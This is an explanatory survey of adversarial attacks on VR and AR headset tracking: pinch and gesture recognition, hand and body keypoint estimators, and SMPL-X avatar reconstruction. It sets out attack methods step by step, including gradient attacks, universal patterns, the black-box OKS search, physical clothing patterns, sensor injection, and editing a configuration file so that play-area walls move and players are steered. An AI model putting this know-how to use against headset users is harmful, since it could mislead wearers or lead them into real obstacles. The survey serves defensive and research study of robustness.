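# Adversarial attacks on avatars, gesture recognition and pose tracking in virtual and augmented reality

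## How a headset turns movement into an avatar and a command

Virtual reality (VR) headsets replace the wearer's view with a computer-generated scene. Augmented reality (AR) headsets add virtual objects to a view of the real room, and many current devices do both. Software on either kind tracks the wearer's head and hands many times a second, and often their gaze and facial expression too. Cameras and motion sensors supply the readings. Learned models and sensor-fusion algorithms (which combine data from several sensors into one estimate) turn these readings into positions, gestures and an avatar, the figure that represents the wearer to other people in a shared virtual space.

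An adversarial attack on this processing is a deliberate disturbance of its input that makes the output wrong. For example, the system may miss a button press, or move an avatar's arm while the user's arm stays still. Much of the vocabulary for these attacks comes from research on image classifiers, which are programs that label photographs. Attacks on headsets are more complicated because the input is a continuous stream from several sensors at once, and because users act on the output with their whole bodies and may be unable to see the room.

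### One pinch, from camera to avatar

Suppose someone wearing a Meta Quest touches thumb to index finger to press a virtual button. The headset's cameras capture the hand, and its IMU (inertial measurement unit, the chip that measures acceleration and rotation) registers the movement of the head. The software needs both because a camera image gives the hand's position only relative to the headset, and the software must also know where the headset is in the room to place the hand in the virtual scene. It tracks the headset with a method called visual-inertial tracking. Between camera frames, it adds up IMU readings to calculate how the headset's orientation and position have changed, then uses the next image to correct the accumulated error.

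Pose estimation then computes the position and orientation of a head, hand or body from sensor data. For a hand, a model locates keypoints, which are landmarks such as the wrist or a fingertip. Meta's *Interactions Setup*, an app developer guide last updated in March 2026, lists 26 keypoints in the layout that follows OpenXR, an open standard for headset software. They are the palm, the wrist, four points along the thumb and five along each of the other fingers.

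The runtime, the system software between the sensors and the apps, gives an app two values for each finger, a yes-or-no value for whether it is pinching and a strength from 0 to 1 for how close the fingertip is to the thumb. The runtime sets the threshold for "yes", and developers cannot change it from their own scripts. An index-finger pinch counts as a press of a controller's trigger, and a ray from the hand (the pointer pose) determines which button it presses. If the palm of the dominant hand is turned towards the face, the same pinch opens the system menu instead. A wrong command can therefore come from an error in the finger distance, the ray or the angle of the palm.

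Meta also reports a confidence level, low or high, and advises developers to check it before acting on a pinch. This is a sensible precaution for when one hand partly hides the other. It may do little against an attack, since a model can produce a wrong answer with equally high confidence when its input has been altered.

A single frame is almost enough to recognise a pinch, because a pinch is a posture. A wave or a swipe is a movement, so its recogniser takes a skeleton sequence, which is the positions of a set of joints over successive frames.

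The same tracking data also drives the avatar. Typical consumer systems measure the tracked points 60 to 144 times a second (Nair, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023, *Truth in Motion*). The headset passes these measurements to the app, a multi-user app streams them to a server, and the server can forward them to other people's devices. The stream covers at least the head and two hands, and a neural network usually infers the elbows, torso and legs. *False Reality* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such network, AvatarJLM, from ByteDance and its headset brand PICO. It estimates the pose of the head and arms from the headset and controllers, then reconstructs the rest of the body. The output of such networks commonly drives a body model, a parametric 3D human mesh such as SMPL-X, which has separate sets of numbers for pose, shape and expression. The receiving device renders this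 mesh as the avatar.

The tracking data drives both the wearer's commands and the avatar that others see, so who notices an error depends on where it enters. An error in the camera image or the keypoints can affect both, making the wearer's click fail and showing onlookers a malformed hand. An error that someone introduces on the server affects only what onlookers see, and the wearer's menus keep working.

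### The inputs and avatars of current headsets

On Apple's Vision Pro, the wearer looks at an item to highlight it and taps the fingers together to open it, as MacRumors' *Apple Vision Pro* explains. A wrong gaze estimate would therefore send a correctly recognised pinch to the wrong button. For the M5 version, introduced in 2025, Apple lists two main cameras, six tracking cameras that face the room, four that face the eyes, a TrueDepth camera, a LiDAR scanner (which measures distance with laser light) and four IMUs. The headset takes input from the hands, eyes and voice. Samsung lists the same three inputs for its Galaxy XR, with four eye-tracking cameras and six external ones, and iFixit's *Galaxy XR* also lists five IMUs and a depth sensor.

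Controllers remain common on cheaper headsets and among gamers. Meta's *Enable Hand Tracking* describes hand tracking on the Quest as a complement to controllers, not a replacement. The Quest 3 and 3S are still on sale, and Engadget's *Valve Steam Frame review* (2026) treats them as direct competitors to Valve's new headset, the Steam Frame. iFixit's *Steam Frame* lists four outward-facing monochrome cameras that track the headset and controllers, and two inward-facing cameras that track the eyes. The headset's controllers have IMUs and are tracked in six degrees of freedom, three of position and three of rotation, according to Valve Developer Community's *Steam Frame*. Sony's PlayStation VR2, listed in SlashGear's *11 Of The Best VR Headsets You Can Buy In 2026*, also combines eye tracking with motion-tracked controllers.

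The specification sheets give less detail about avatars. Apple's mentions Personas, the likenesses that people see of each other on FaceTime calls, only in a footnote about battery tests. When Apple unveiled the headset, MacRumors (2023) reported that depth sensors scan the wearer's face to create a Persona. The scan that sets a Persona's appearance and the live tracking that moves it could therefore go wrong at different times.

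### Adversarial perturbations and how to compute them

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a model's input, chosen to make its output wrong. If the input is $x$, a list of numbers that might be pixels, joint coordinates or IMU readings, and the perturbation is $\delta$, the model receives $x+\delta$. The perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, is the largest change the attacker allows, measured by a stated norm or physical limit. With the commonly used $L_\infty$ norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$ means that no number in $x$ changes by more than $\epsilon$. For joint positions, the budget might be a few millimetres, perhaps with the condition that bone lengths stay the same.

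The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the simplest way to spend the budget. It needs a loss $L(x,y)$, a number that grows as the model's output for $x$ departs from the correct answer $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each input number, how fast the loss rises as that number rises. FGSM moves every number by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

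This takes one gradient and one step, and it treats the model as if it were linear across the whole budget. Neural networks are not linear, so projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and computes the gradient afresh after each:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t,y))\big)$$

If a number has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves it back to the limit. Attackers often repeat the run several times from random starting points within the limit and keep the most damaging result. To force a particular wrong answer, the attacker replaces $y$ with that answer and subtracts the step, which lowers the loss for that answer.

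A toy pinch detector takes three numbers, computes a score $s = 2a - b + 0.5c$ and reports a pinch when $s$ is positive. The input $(0.1,\ 0.1,\ 0)$ scores $0.2 - 0.1 + 0 = 0.1$, so the detector reports a pinch. An attacker can change each number by at most 0.05. The gradient of the score is $(2,\ -1,\ 0.5)$, so the attacker lowers the score by reducing $a$ and $c$ and raising $b$. The input becomes $(0.05,\ 0.15,\ -0.05)$, which scores $0.1 - 0.15 - 0.025 = -0.075$, and the detector misses the pinch. The score has dropped by $0.05 \times (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.175$. PGD with steps of 0.02 would reach the same point on its third step, when the projection cuts a total change of 0.06 in each number back to 0.05. Its smaller steps don't lower the score any further here, because a linear model has the same gradient everywhere.

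Ordinary noise of the same size succeeds a quarter of the time, while the attacker always succeeds. If a coin toss decides the direction of each of the three changes, two of the eight possible outcomes push the score below zero. The gap is modest with three inputs but widens as the number of inputs grows. When $n$ inputs carry equal weight, the attacker's changes all add up and their effect grows like $n$, while random changes mostly cancel and their typical effect grows like $\sqrt{n}$. One frame of 26 hand keypoints in three dimensions contains 78 numbers, so the attacker's effect is proportional to 78 and the typical effect of noise to about 9.

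The choice of norm also changes the result. If the limit of 0.05 applied to the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation instead of to each number, the attacker could lower the toy score by at most about 0.115, which is barely enough to flip it. Two experiments that both use a limit of 0.05 may therefore test attackers of quite different strength.

FGSM and PGD as written are white-box attacks, which use full knowledge of the model. A black-box attacker has only the model's outputs or a substitute model. An attacker could work out the toy detector's weights from its outputs by changing $a$, $b$ and $c$ slightly, one at a time, and measuring how the score changes. If the detector returned only yes or no, the attacker would need many more tries.

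A perturbation transfers if it is computed on one model and also works against another. Someone who built a substitute detector with weights 1.5, −0.8 and 0.9 would compute the same perturbation, because FGSM uses only the signs. Real networks match each other less closely, so testing is the only way to know how far a perturbation transfers. This seriously limits what the research can establish about headsets on sale, because neither Apple's specification sheet nor Meta's developer guide discloses the tracking models. A successful white-box attack on a public hand-tracking model is at most a reason to suspect that the model inside a Quest is also vulnerable.

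### What counts as a successful attack

A gesture recogniser is a classifier that picks one label from a list, and that label is either right or wrong. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that meet the attacker's stated goal, so it depends on the goal chosen. Making the recogniser miss a pinch is easier than making it report a swipe. The rate also depends on which gestures are counted. If a recogniser labels 80 of 100 gestures correctly, an attack might leave 20 of those 80 correct and repair none of the others. The attack then succeeds on 75% of the gestures the recogniser originally got right (60 of 80). If every wrong label counts as a success, the rate is 80%, although a quarter of those errors were there before the attack.

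Jiang and colleagues tested sensor attacks on commercial headsets and counted an attempt as successful when it disturbed a given service. For the service that locates the headset, they report between 15 and 19 successes in 20 attempts, depending on the device. Samples this small leave the success rate uncertain, since 15 successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 51% to 91%.

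Finding a hand is regression, where the output is a set of coordinates and some error is always present. An attacker cannot flip anything. Success has to mean that the error grew, by a stated amount or past a stated limit, and researchers use two main measures. PCK (percentage of correct keypoints) is the share of keypoints that the model places within a chosen distance of their true position. Experimenters often set that distance as a fraction of the size of the head, torso or hand. Mean joint error is the average distance between estimated positions $\hat p_i$ and true positions $p_i$ over all $N$ joints, usually in millimetres:

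$$\text{mean joint error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|\hat p_i - p_i\|$$

An attack's effect on PCK and mean joint error doesn't determine whether the headset still registers a pinch. For example, with 26 hand keypoints and a PCK limit of 20 mm, an attack that moves only the tip of the index finger by 26 mm produces a mean joint error of 1 mm and leaves PCK at 96%, but the thumb and finger no longer touch, so the pinch is lost. An attack that moves every keypoint 15 mm to the left produces a mean joint error of 15 mm and leaves PCK at 100%. The thumb and finger still touch, so the pinch still registers, though perhaps on the neighbouring button. Many studies also align the estimated wrist or pelvis with the true one before they measure error, which would remove this second error completely. A paper on pose estimation can therefore report a large effect that has no consequence for commands,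 or a small effect that has a serious one.

At the sampling rates that Nair and colleagues give, a single measurement lasts between 7 and 17 milliseconds. Meta also filters the pointing ray before any app receives it, so the smoothing may remove an attack that corrupts only one frame. Results on single images therefore need to be rechecked before anyone applies them to a headset.

### Where an attacker can get in

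An attack through the headset's surroundings requires the least access. The attacker only needs to reach a place where someone will wear the headset and put something in view of its cameras, such as a printed pattern, a patterned sleeve or a light. This gives the attacker less control, because the pattern has to work from different distances and angles and in changing light, and it can alter only the part of the image that it covers.

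Sensor injection, which uses sound, light or electromagnetic signals to make a sensor report something that did not happen, requires more equipment and preparation. Jiang and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot access the headset's software or firmware, but can learn from datasheets which sensors it contains and can practise beforehand on an identical model. They trace the effect from the signal to the sensor, then to a service such as headset positioning, and finally to what the wearer perceives and does.

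A false reading does the most harm when no other reading checks it. Automatic lens-spacing adjustment depends on a single magnetic sensor. Controller tracking combines an IMU with an infrared camera, and each corrects the other, so an injected signal has to overcome that correction. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the wearer sees nothing of the real room, so they exclude mixed-reality devices. This assumption suits a Quest running a fully virtual game better than a Vision Pro or Galaxy XR showing its wearer the room.

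An attacker can act at several points in the data stream, with different privileges at each. *SoK*, a review of research on VR privacy by Munilla Garrido, Nair and Song, distinguishes four adversaries. Whoever controls the hardware and firmware can read raw sensor data and alter what reaches the app. The app's developer receives processed data and can alter both the displayed image and the data sent to the server. The server's operator can change the motion of everyone's avatar before passing it on. Another user only receives the stream and interacts with the target. Munilla Garrido and colleagues devised this scheme to study who can spy on a user, but it applies equally well to tampering.

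Someone with this kind of access may not need an adversarial perturbation. *Security and Privacy in Virtual Reality* (Giaretta, 2022) describes experiments by Casey and colleagues on an HTC Vive and an Oculus Rift. By editing a plain-text OpenVR configuration file, they moved the virtual walls that keep a player from hitting real ones, and steered players to a chosen spot without their noticing. The software used the false numbers without any learned model making a mistake. In much of the research on gesture recognition, the experimenter changes joint coordinates directly in a file. An attacker who could do that on a real headset could usually replace the whole gesture. Small, careful changes make sense mainly when somebody is checking the data for anything implausible, or when the attacker is the wearer, who sends their own motion to a model that someone else runs.

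Training data is the entry point furthest from the victim. An attacker who contributes to a dataset, or supplies a pretrained model that a developer builds on, can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger activates later. The attacker can do this without access to any headset, possibly years before the device ships, but still needs one of the other ways in to get the trigger to the model.

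There appears to be no documented attack of these kinds on a headset user outside research. Jiang and colleagues worked with volunteers and devices they controlled, and the attacks by Casey and colleagues were also demonstrations. The lack of reports is fairly weak evidence that nobody has tried, because most people would mistake a missed pinch or a boundary that had drifted by half a metre for a tracking fault and restart the headset.

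## Attacks on finding body and hand joints in camera images

The camera image is the earliest point at which an attacker can disturb hand or body tracking. Most research on such attacks uses colour photographs of whole people, not a headset's view of its wearer's hands. This research still explains how the attacks work, because networks that find joints in either kind of image share the same basic designs.

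### How a network finds a joint, and how an attacker moves it

A keypoint detector can give its answer in two forms. With direct regression, the last layer of the network outputs two numbers for each keypoint, its horizontal and vertical position. DeepPose, an early neural pose estimator from 2014, works this way. The alternative is a heatmap, a grid over the image with a score in every cell. The network outputs one heatmap per keypoint, and the software takes the highest-scoring cell as the position. Heatmaps have become the more common form, according to Lan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-based Human Pose Estimation via Deep Learning*, a survey of the field. During training, the ideal heatmap for keypoint $k$ is a smooth bump around its true position $p_k$, and $\sigma$ sets the width of the bump:

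$$H_k(p) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|p-p_k\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The usual training loss is the mean squared error (MSE) between this ideal heatmap and the one the network produced.

An attacker who knows the network can reuse its training loss to work out how to alter the image. To move the detected wrist to a chosen place, the attacker replaces the true heatmap with one that peaks there and adjusts the image until the network's output is close to it. To make the wrist disappear, the attacker uses a target heatmap that is near zero everywhere, so that even the highest-scoring cell scores too low for the software to accept. If the attacker only needs the prediction to be wrong, they keep the true heatmap as the target and adjust the image to increase the loss.

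This last attack can increase the squared error without moving the predicted joint. Suppose a wrist's heatmap scores 1 at the true position and 0 at a spot far away. Lowering the true score to 0.2 adds 0.64 to the squared error, but the predicted position doesn't change, because 0.2 is still the highest score on the grid. Lowering the true score to 0.49 and raising the distant one to 0.51 adds only about 0.52, but moves the predicted wrist to the distant spot.

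Cisse, Adi and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, designed a loss that avoids this problem. They wanted to lower PCKh, the version of PCK that counts a keypoint as correct if it lies within half a head size of its true position. PCKh has no useful gradient, since a keypoint is either inside the limit or outside it. Their loss multiplies the error measure by a probability that does have one:

$$\ell_H = P_{\gamma\sim\mathcal N(0,1)}\big[\,g(x,y)-g(x,\hat y)<\gamma\,\big]\cdot \ell(\hat y,y)$$

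Here $g(x,y)$ is the network's score for the correct answer, $g(x,\hat y)$ is its score for a wrong one, and $\ell(\hat y,y)$ is the error that the wrong answer would cause. For pose estimation, $\hat y$ is the best-scoring position outside the permitted distance from the true position. The probability rises as the score for $\hat y$ increases relative to the score for the true position, so following the gradient raises the first score and lowers the second. The gradient is largest when the two scores are nearly equal.

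### Resistance to one step, collapse after a hundred

Shah, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation*, attacked six single-person pose estimators on two large sets of annotated photographs, MPII and COCO. They concluded that pose estimators resist attack better than image classifiers do. With a budget of 8 brightness levels out of 255, one FGSM step left the least affected network with about 75% of its original PCKh. Ten smaller PGD-style steps left it with about 20%, and a hundred steps left every network with less than 5%. Earlier work had found that about ten steps at that budget were enough to make classifiers fail completely. Shah and colleagues also compared their results with attacks on segmentation, where a network labels every pixel, and acknowledged that PCKh is more lenient than the measure used for segmentation.

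Lan and colleagues report a result that seems to contradict this, in which an attack cut the PCK of the hourglass network, a widely used heatmap design, from 89.4 to 0.57. They cite the paper that introduced the network, but the figure comes from Cisse and colleagues, who attacked an hourglass network on 3,000 MPII images. They had full access to the network and took 100 steps with their own loss. With the MSE loss, 100 steps lowered PCKh only to 24.12.

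The two findings are compatible. Shah and colleagues called pose estimators relatively robust because one step did little harm and complete failure took many. The figure of 0.57 was reached after many steps, with a loss written for the measure. The choice of loss doesn't explain the whole difference. A PCKh of 24.12 is still 27% of the original, whereas Shah and colleagues got below 5% in 100 steps with the ordinary training loss. They moved every pixel by the sign of its gradient and capped the change to each one. Cisse and colleagues followed the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and measured the size of the change afterwards. Both figures therefore depend on the attack as well as on the hourglass network.

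The choice of loss also affects the comparison between heatmaps and regression. Shah and colleagues gave both designs the same kind of backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the image. After ten steps at a budget of 8, the heatmap version kept 17.3% of its accuracy and the regression version 6.8%, even though the regression version was pretrained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, which otherwise improved robustness in their tests. But part of the gap probably arose because the attack on the heatmap version was weaker. As they point out, the regression loss corresponds closely to PCKh and the heatmap loss does not, so steps that increase a heatmap loss can be wasted, as in the wrist example. Attacking both designs with a loss like Houdini's would be a fairer test.

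Under attack, DeepPose often produced bodies that no person could have. But Cisse and colleagues noted in the July 2017 preprint of *Houdini* that the hourglass network's wrong poses looked plausible, with typical mistakes such as swapped left and right limbs. Shah and colleagues looked for signs of an attack in the heatmaps and found that the bumps kept nearly their usual shape in the wrong place. A confidence value based on the height or shape of a bump might therefore not reveal the attack.

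### Vulnerable joints and patterns that fit any image

Some joints resisted attack much better than others. On average across the six networks, the neck kept 35% of its accuracy under a multi-step attack, the head 24%, the wrist 12%, the knee and ankle about 5% each, and the hip 3%. Shah and colleagues suggest that training photographs, cropped around a person, nearly always show the head in the same area, which makes it hard to shift the network's prediction elsewhere. A headset's cameras don't capture the wearer's head or neck, the two most robust joints. The order was different when the attack tried to move a joint to a chosen place, with about 82% of hips but only 51% of wrists reaching the target.

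All these attacks compute a new perturbation for every image, which is difficult when a camera delivers a new frame every few milliseconds. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker computes in advance and adds to any image. Shah and colleagues built theirs by adding up small steps over 25,925 training images. With a budget of 16, the patterns left the networks with an average of 9.9% of their original accuracy on new images. With only 2,500 training images, the networks kept 18%. Enlarged for viewing, the patterns for heatmap networks showed ghostly arms and legs scattered across the frame, and the networks often predicted the same wrong pose for different photographs.

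Universal patterns also depend less on alignment with the image. When Shah and colleagues mirrored a perturbation made for one image, the network recovered to 70–75% of its accuracy, but a mirrored universal pattern did as much harm as the original pattern. This is an advantage when the camera moves with the wearer's head, although mirroring is a much simpler change than a new viewpoint.

The patterns were less effective against networks other than the one they were computed on. A pattern computed on an eight-stage hourglass network left a related design with 47% of its accuracy and a more distant one with 78%. Averaged over patterns from the other networks, each target kept between 62% and 78% of its accuracy. Shah and colleagues describe this as enough to make pose estimators useless, which seems too strong when the systems keep about two-thirds of their accuracy. Mroczek and Kepski, whose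 own attack comes next, cite 2026 work by Chen and colleagues that aims to improve transfer between pose estimators, so the 2019 figures may understate what an attacker can do now.

Shah and colleagues also asked 36 people to compare 31 pairs of original and altered photographs. At a budget of 8, they estimated a 48% chance that a randomly chosen person would notice a difference in a randomly chosen image. At 16, the budget of the universal patterns, the estimate was 78%. Visibility matters less inside a headset than when an attacker publishes an altered photograph, because the wearer doesn't normally see the raw images from the tracking cameras.

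An attack can also make a network detect people who aren't there. Shah and colleagues tested a network that finds every joint in the picture and then groups the joints into bodies. After ten steps at a budget of 8, the number of people it detected rose from about 2 per image to 119. A single step produced human skeletons in one photograph of giraffes. A hand tracker limited to two hands can't produce as many false detections, but a false hand could still take the place of a real one.

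Their most relevant result for a pinch gesture may be a small test of depth. They attacked the part of a 3D pose estimator that predicts how far away each joint is, and the mean joint error rose from 60 mm to 360 mm. An untrained network has an error of 300 to 400 mm, so the attack removed nearly all of what the network had learned about depth.

### The OKS Attack, step by step

In September 2026, Mroczek and Kepski (2026), in *A Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Human Pose Estimation and Keypoint-Based Action Recognition Models*, presented an attack on video that needs no gradients or confidence scores. The attacker only submits frames and reads the keypoints that come back. The attack judges its progress by object keypoint similarity (OKS), a measure of how closely two poses agree:

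$$\mathrm{OKS}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\exp\!\left(-\frac{d_i^2}{2s^2\kappa_i^2}\right)$$

The sum runs over the $M$ visible keypoints, $d_i$ is the distance between keypoint $i$'s two positions, $s$ is the size of the person, and $\kappa_i$ sets the error tolerance for that type of joint. Identical poses score 1. If $s\kappa_i$ is 10 pixels, a 10-pixel shift reduces a keypoint's contribution to 0.61 and a 20-pixel shift reduces it to 0.14. Because the measure responds to small shifts, it can guide a search long before any joint counts as wrong.

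The search goes as follows:

1. The attacker runs the estimator on the clean frame and keeps the resulting pose as a reference. The true pose isn't necessary.
2. The attacker adds random noise to the frame as a first perturbation.
3. The attacker generates 30 random variations, which change the pattern of the noise but not its overall size, and submits each one.
4. Each variation gets a score. Its OKS with the current frame's clean pose counts for 90%, and its OKS with the previous frame's clean pose counts for 10%. The lowest score wins.
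5. The attacker enlarges the winning perturbation slightly, caps the change to any pixel value at 10, and repeats the search, for 15 rounds in all.
6. The next frame starts from a weakened copy of the finished perturbation instead of fresh noise.

The last step works because consecutive frames look alike, so noise that disturbed the pose in one frame is a good starting point for the next. This step also saves queries, though the attack may still use up to 902 per frame.

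Mroczek and Kepski tested four pose estimators on part of Penn Action, a collection of sports videos. ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2 look for keypoints inside a box that a detector has drawn around the person, while the two versions of YOLO-Pose find the person and the keypoints at once. Mroczek and Kepski then passed the poses to PoseC3D, a network that recognises actions from keypoints, and compared the attack with random noise that had the same budget and number of queries.

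| Pose estimator | Fall in OKS under attack | Action accuracy, clean | With random noise | With OKS Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.132 | 79.03% | 78.06% | 72.85% |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.149 | 73.52% | 72.38% | 66.30% |
| YOLO-Pose M | 0.080 | 76.80% | 72.53% | 69.87% |
| YOLO-Pose S | 0.115 | 71.73% | 65.33% | 57.87% |

The attack reduces action accuracy more than random noise does in every case, but the margin varies. Noise alone accounts for about a sixth of the lost accuracy for ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, nearly half for YOLO-Pose S, and more than 60% for YOLO-Pose M. YOLO-Pose S has the largest drop, almost 14 points, but much of it comes from ordinary sensitivity to noisy images.

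For the two estimators that first draw a box around the person, much of the damage occurs before the search for keypoints begins. With ResNet-50, the average number of missed person detections per video rose from about 5 to 16. When Mroczek and Kepski gave the keypoint network boxes from the clean frames, the fall in OKS shrank from 0.132 to 0.054. With boxes from the dataset's annotations, it was 0.041. So roughly 60% of the effect came through the detector, compared with about 43% for MobileNetV2. If a hand tracker also draws a box before it looks for fingers, an attacker may find it easier to make the tracker miss the whole hand than to make one finger appear bent.

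The action labels changed mostly in videos that were already difficult. With ResNet-50, the average OKS before the attack was 0.62 in videos whose label changed and 0.76 in the others. PoseC3D had also not been trained on Penn Action, so a recogniser trained for these sports might be less affected by the attack.

The perturbation is noticeable. Structural similarity, a measure on which identical images score 1, was between 0.68 and 0.71, compared with more than 0.99 for the Houdini attack on pose. With only black-box access, the attacker distorts the image more and needs more time. Quest 2 hand tracking delivers poses 72 times a second, according to *Holo-Dex* (2022), a project that uses the headset to teach a robot hand. At 902 queries per frame, a live attack at that rate would need about 65,000 queries a second. The method suits attacks on recorded video, or attacks that use a perturbation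 prepared in advance on a similar system.

### Hands, infrared images and printed patterns

A headset's view of the hands is very different from a sports video. The Quest 2 in *Holo-Dex* follows the hands with four monochrome cameras. The Quest Pro also uses four cameras, which view the hands from above, and the back of the hand often hides the fingertips. *Can Virtual Reality Protect Users from Keystroke Inference Attacks?* (2023) tried to recover typed text from an avatar's hand movements. For both people analysed, the tracked depth was wrong by more than twice the height of a key in over half of the keystrokes, even though nobody was attacking the tracker. An experiment on fingertip depth therefore needs a baseline like the random noise in the OKS study, or the tracker's ordinary errors will be mistaken for effects of the attack. Hidden fingertips may also be easier to attack, since the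 network has to guess their position from the rest of the hand, but this is conjecture.

*Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) includes an experiment on a simpler task than finding joints, using near-infrared hand images from the Leap Motion, a stereo sensor. A basic classifier learned from 30 images to tell a pointing index finger from an L shape, and training it on attacked images made it less robust. With only two postures and no keypoints, the experiment is weak evidence about modern hand trackers. The images show a bright hand against a dark background, so a poster on the wall would have little influence on them. A pattern on a glove or sleeve could have more influence, but only if its inks also differ in infrared. Colours that contrast strongly to the eye may look almost the same to an infrared camera.

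The closest physical experiments use clothing to hide a person from a detector. The attacker optimises a printed pattern over many simulated angles, distances and distortions, so that it doesn't depend on one exact view. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) reports that one such T-shirt fooled the YOLOv2 detector in 74% of digital tests and 57% of physical ones. In the original paper, *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (2019), success dropped sharply at a viewing angle of 30° because part of the pattern was out of sight. *AdvTiles* (2026) covers larger areas of clothing with an arrangement of learned tiles that resembles ordinary camouflage, partly because a small patch covers so little of the body.

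A glove would have the same problems, but worse, because fingers bend, overlap and turn through far more than 30° in a second, and each movement hides or stretches part of the print. The detector results from the OKS study suggest that a glove would be most likely to work if it only had to make the tracker lose the hand. The wearer would probably notice the lost tracking quickly, and the attacker would also have to get the wearer to put the glove on.

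An attacker can change a room's lighting without touching anyone. In *When Human Pose Estimation Meets Robustness*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2021) measured how 15 kinds of ordinary image damage affect the accuracy of body pose estimators. A ResNet-50 estimator's average precision, a standard accuracy score, fell from 70.4 on clean COCO images to 47.8 on damaged ones. Every estimator they tested lost less accuracy from changes in brightness and weather than from motion blur or zoom blur. Making a room brighter or darker may therefore be a poor attack, unless the cameras can no longer expose the image properly. A projected pattern of light and shadow could be more effective, since it can add false edges to the hand. Wang and colleagues didn't test deliberate patterns, and infrared cameras may not register visible light.

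### How far the body results apply to a headset

None of these researchers attacked a headset's hand tracker, and the percentages from body photographs shouldn't be applied to one. If a headset uses a similar network, someone with its weights and control over its input pixels could very likely move the keypoints. An outsider has neither and must use physical objects or light to mislead several cameras that view the hand from different positions. There is little evidence on how well this works, and attacks made for one body network transferred poorly to others, which is a reason to expect an outsider to succeed less often.

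Comparing views from several cameras detects some attacks better than others. If an attacker alters the image from only one camera, the fingertip's position in that image becomes inconsistent with the other views. A printed shape that resembles a fingertip is harder to detect this way because it occupies a real point in space. Views in which it is mistaken for the finger will all place the finger at the same wrong point. Whether a tracker would accept such a decoy depends on how much it relies on the shape and previous motion of the whole hand.

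However, the body studies use a limit of half a head size, roughly 10 cm on an adult, which is much looser than the 20 mm in the earlier pinch example. Under that limit, a thumb and index finger held 5 cm apart and the same fingers pressed together could both count as correct. A low attack success rate on bodies therefore doesn't show that a pinch is safe.

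## Attacks on building an avatar from an image

A keypoint detector provides joint positions, but an avatar also needs a surface, a body shape, finger poses and a face. Estimating all of these from one ordinary photograph is called expressive human pose and shape estimation (EHPS). Two attacks published in 2025, the Tangible Attack (TBA) and LatentStealth, add noise to the photograph to make the resulting avatar wrong.

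### The 179 numbers behind an SMPL-X avatar

The networks in both attacks describe a person with SMPL-X, a body model that Pavlakos, Choutas and colleagues (2019), in *Expressive Body Capture*, built from several thousand 3D scans. It starts from a template mesh with 10,475 vertices, the corner points of the small triangles that make up the skin. Three sets of numbers turn the template into a particular person in a particular position:

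- **Pose:** three numbers per joint give its rotation relative to the joint before it in the skeleton. The attacks use 53 rotations. As *Monocular Expressive Body Regression through Body-Driven Attention* (2020) lists them, 22 belong to the body, 15 to each hand and one to the jaw. One of the body's 22 turns the whole figure. SMPL-X also has two eyeball joints, which this count leaves out.
- **Shape:** ten numbers describe how the person's build differs from the average.
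- **Expression:** ten numbers deform the face.

That makes 159 + 10 + 10 = 179 numbers. To produce a mesh, the software first reshapes the template:

$$T = \bar T + B_S(\beta) + B_E(\psi) + B_P(\theta)$$

Here $\bar T$ is the template, and $\beta$, $\psi$ and $\theta$ are the shape, expression and pose numbers. Each shape number scales a fixed pattern of vertex shifts derived from the scans, and $B_S$ is the sum of the scaled patterns. $B_E$ is the corresponding sum for facial expression. $B_P$ corrects the skin for the pose, for example where an elbow bends. The software then calculates where this body's joints are and rotates the vertices around them. A vertex near the elbow moves with both the upper arm and the forearm, in fixed proportions.

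Rotating a joint moves everything further along the limb, so equal errors in the pose numbers can have very different effects. If the wrist is half a metre from the shoulder, a 10° error at the shoulder moves it by about 9 cm. The same error at the last joint of a finger moves the fingertip by about 4 mm.

There are two ways to get the numbers from a photograph. One, used by Pavlakos and colleagues, is to detect 2D keypoints and then adjust the SMPL-X numbers until the model's joints line up with the keypoints. Penalties discourage extreme bends at the elbows and knees, and body parts that pass through each other. The keypoint attacks in the previous section could mislead this method, although the penalties would rule out some of the stranger poses. The method also weights each keypoint by the detector's confidence, which can stay high under attack.

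The alternative is to regress the SMPL-X numbers directly from the image. This is much faster, and both attacks target this approach. Their main target is *SMPLer-X* (2023), a family of networks trained on up to 4.5 million examples. Its four versions, S, B, L and H, range from 32 million to 662 million parameters, according to *SMPLest-X* (2025), which presents a newer estimator. The other two targets, OSX and Hand4Whole, have different designs.

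### How the Tangible Attack makes its noise

TBA, which Li, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Hidden Vulnerabilities in Digital Human Generation via Adversarial Attacks*, introduced, uses two image-generating networks to make the noise, then refines it:

1. A variational autoencoder (VAE) produces one noise image. A VAE compresses its input into a smaller set of numbers, called a latent representation, and builds an image from it. This one receives random noise together with features of the photograph.
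2. ControlNet, an add-on that lets an input image steer the image generator Stable Diffusion, produces another noise image. It also receives a text prompt, which asks for noise on the person's torso that the naked eye can't see.
3. The attack adds both noise images to the photograph and runs the result through SMPLer-X-H, the largest version.
4. A loss measures how far the SMPL-X numbers have moved, and the attack adjusts both generators to move them further. It repeats this for ten rounds.
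5. PGD refines the combined noise with further small steps.

The adversarial loss compares the network's output for the altered photograph $x'$ with its output for the clean one $x$:

$$L_{\text{adv}} = -\sum_{k}\|F_k(x')-F_k(x)\|^2$$

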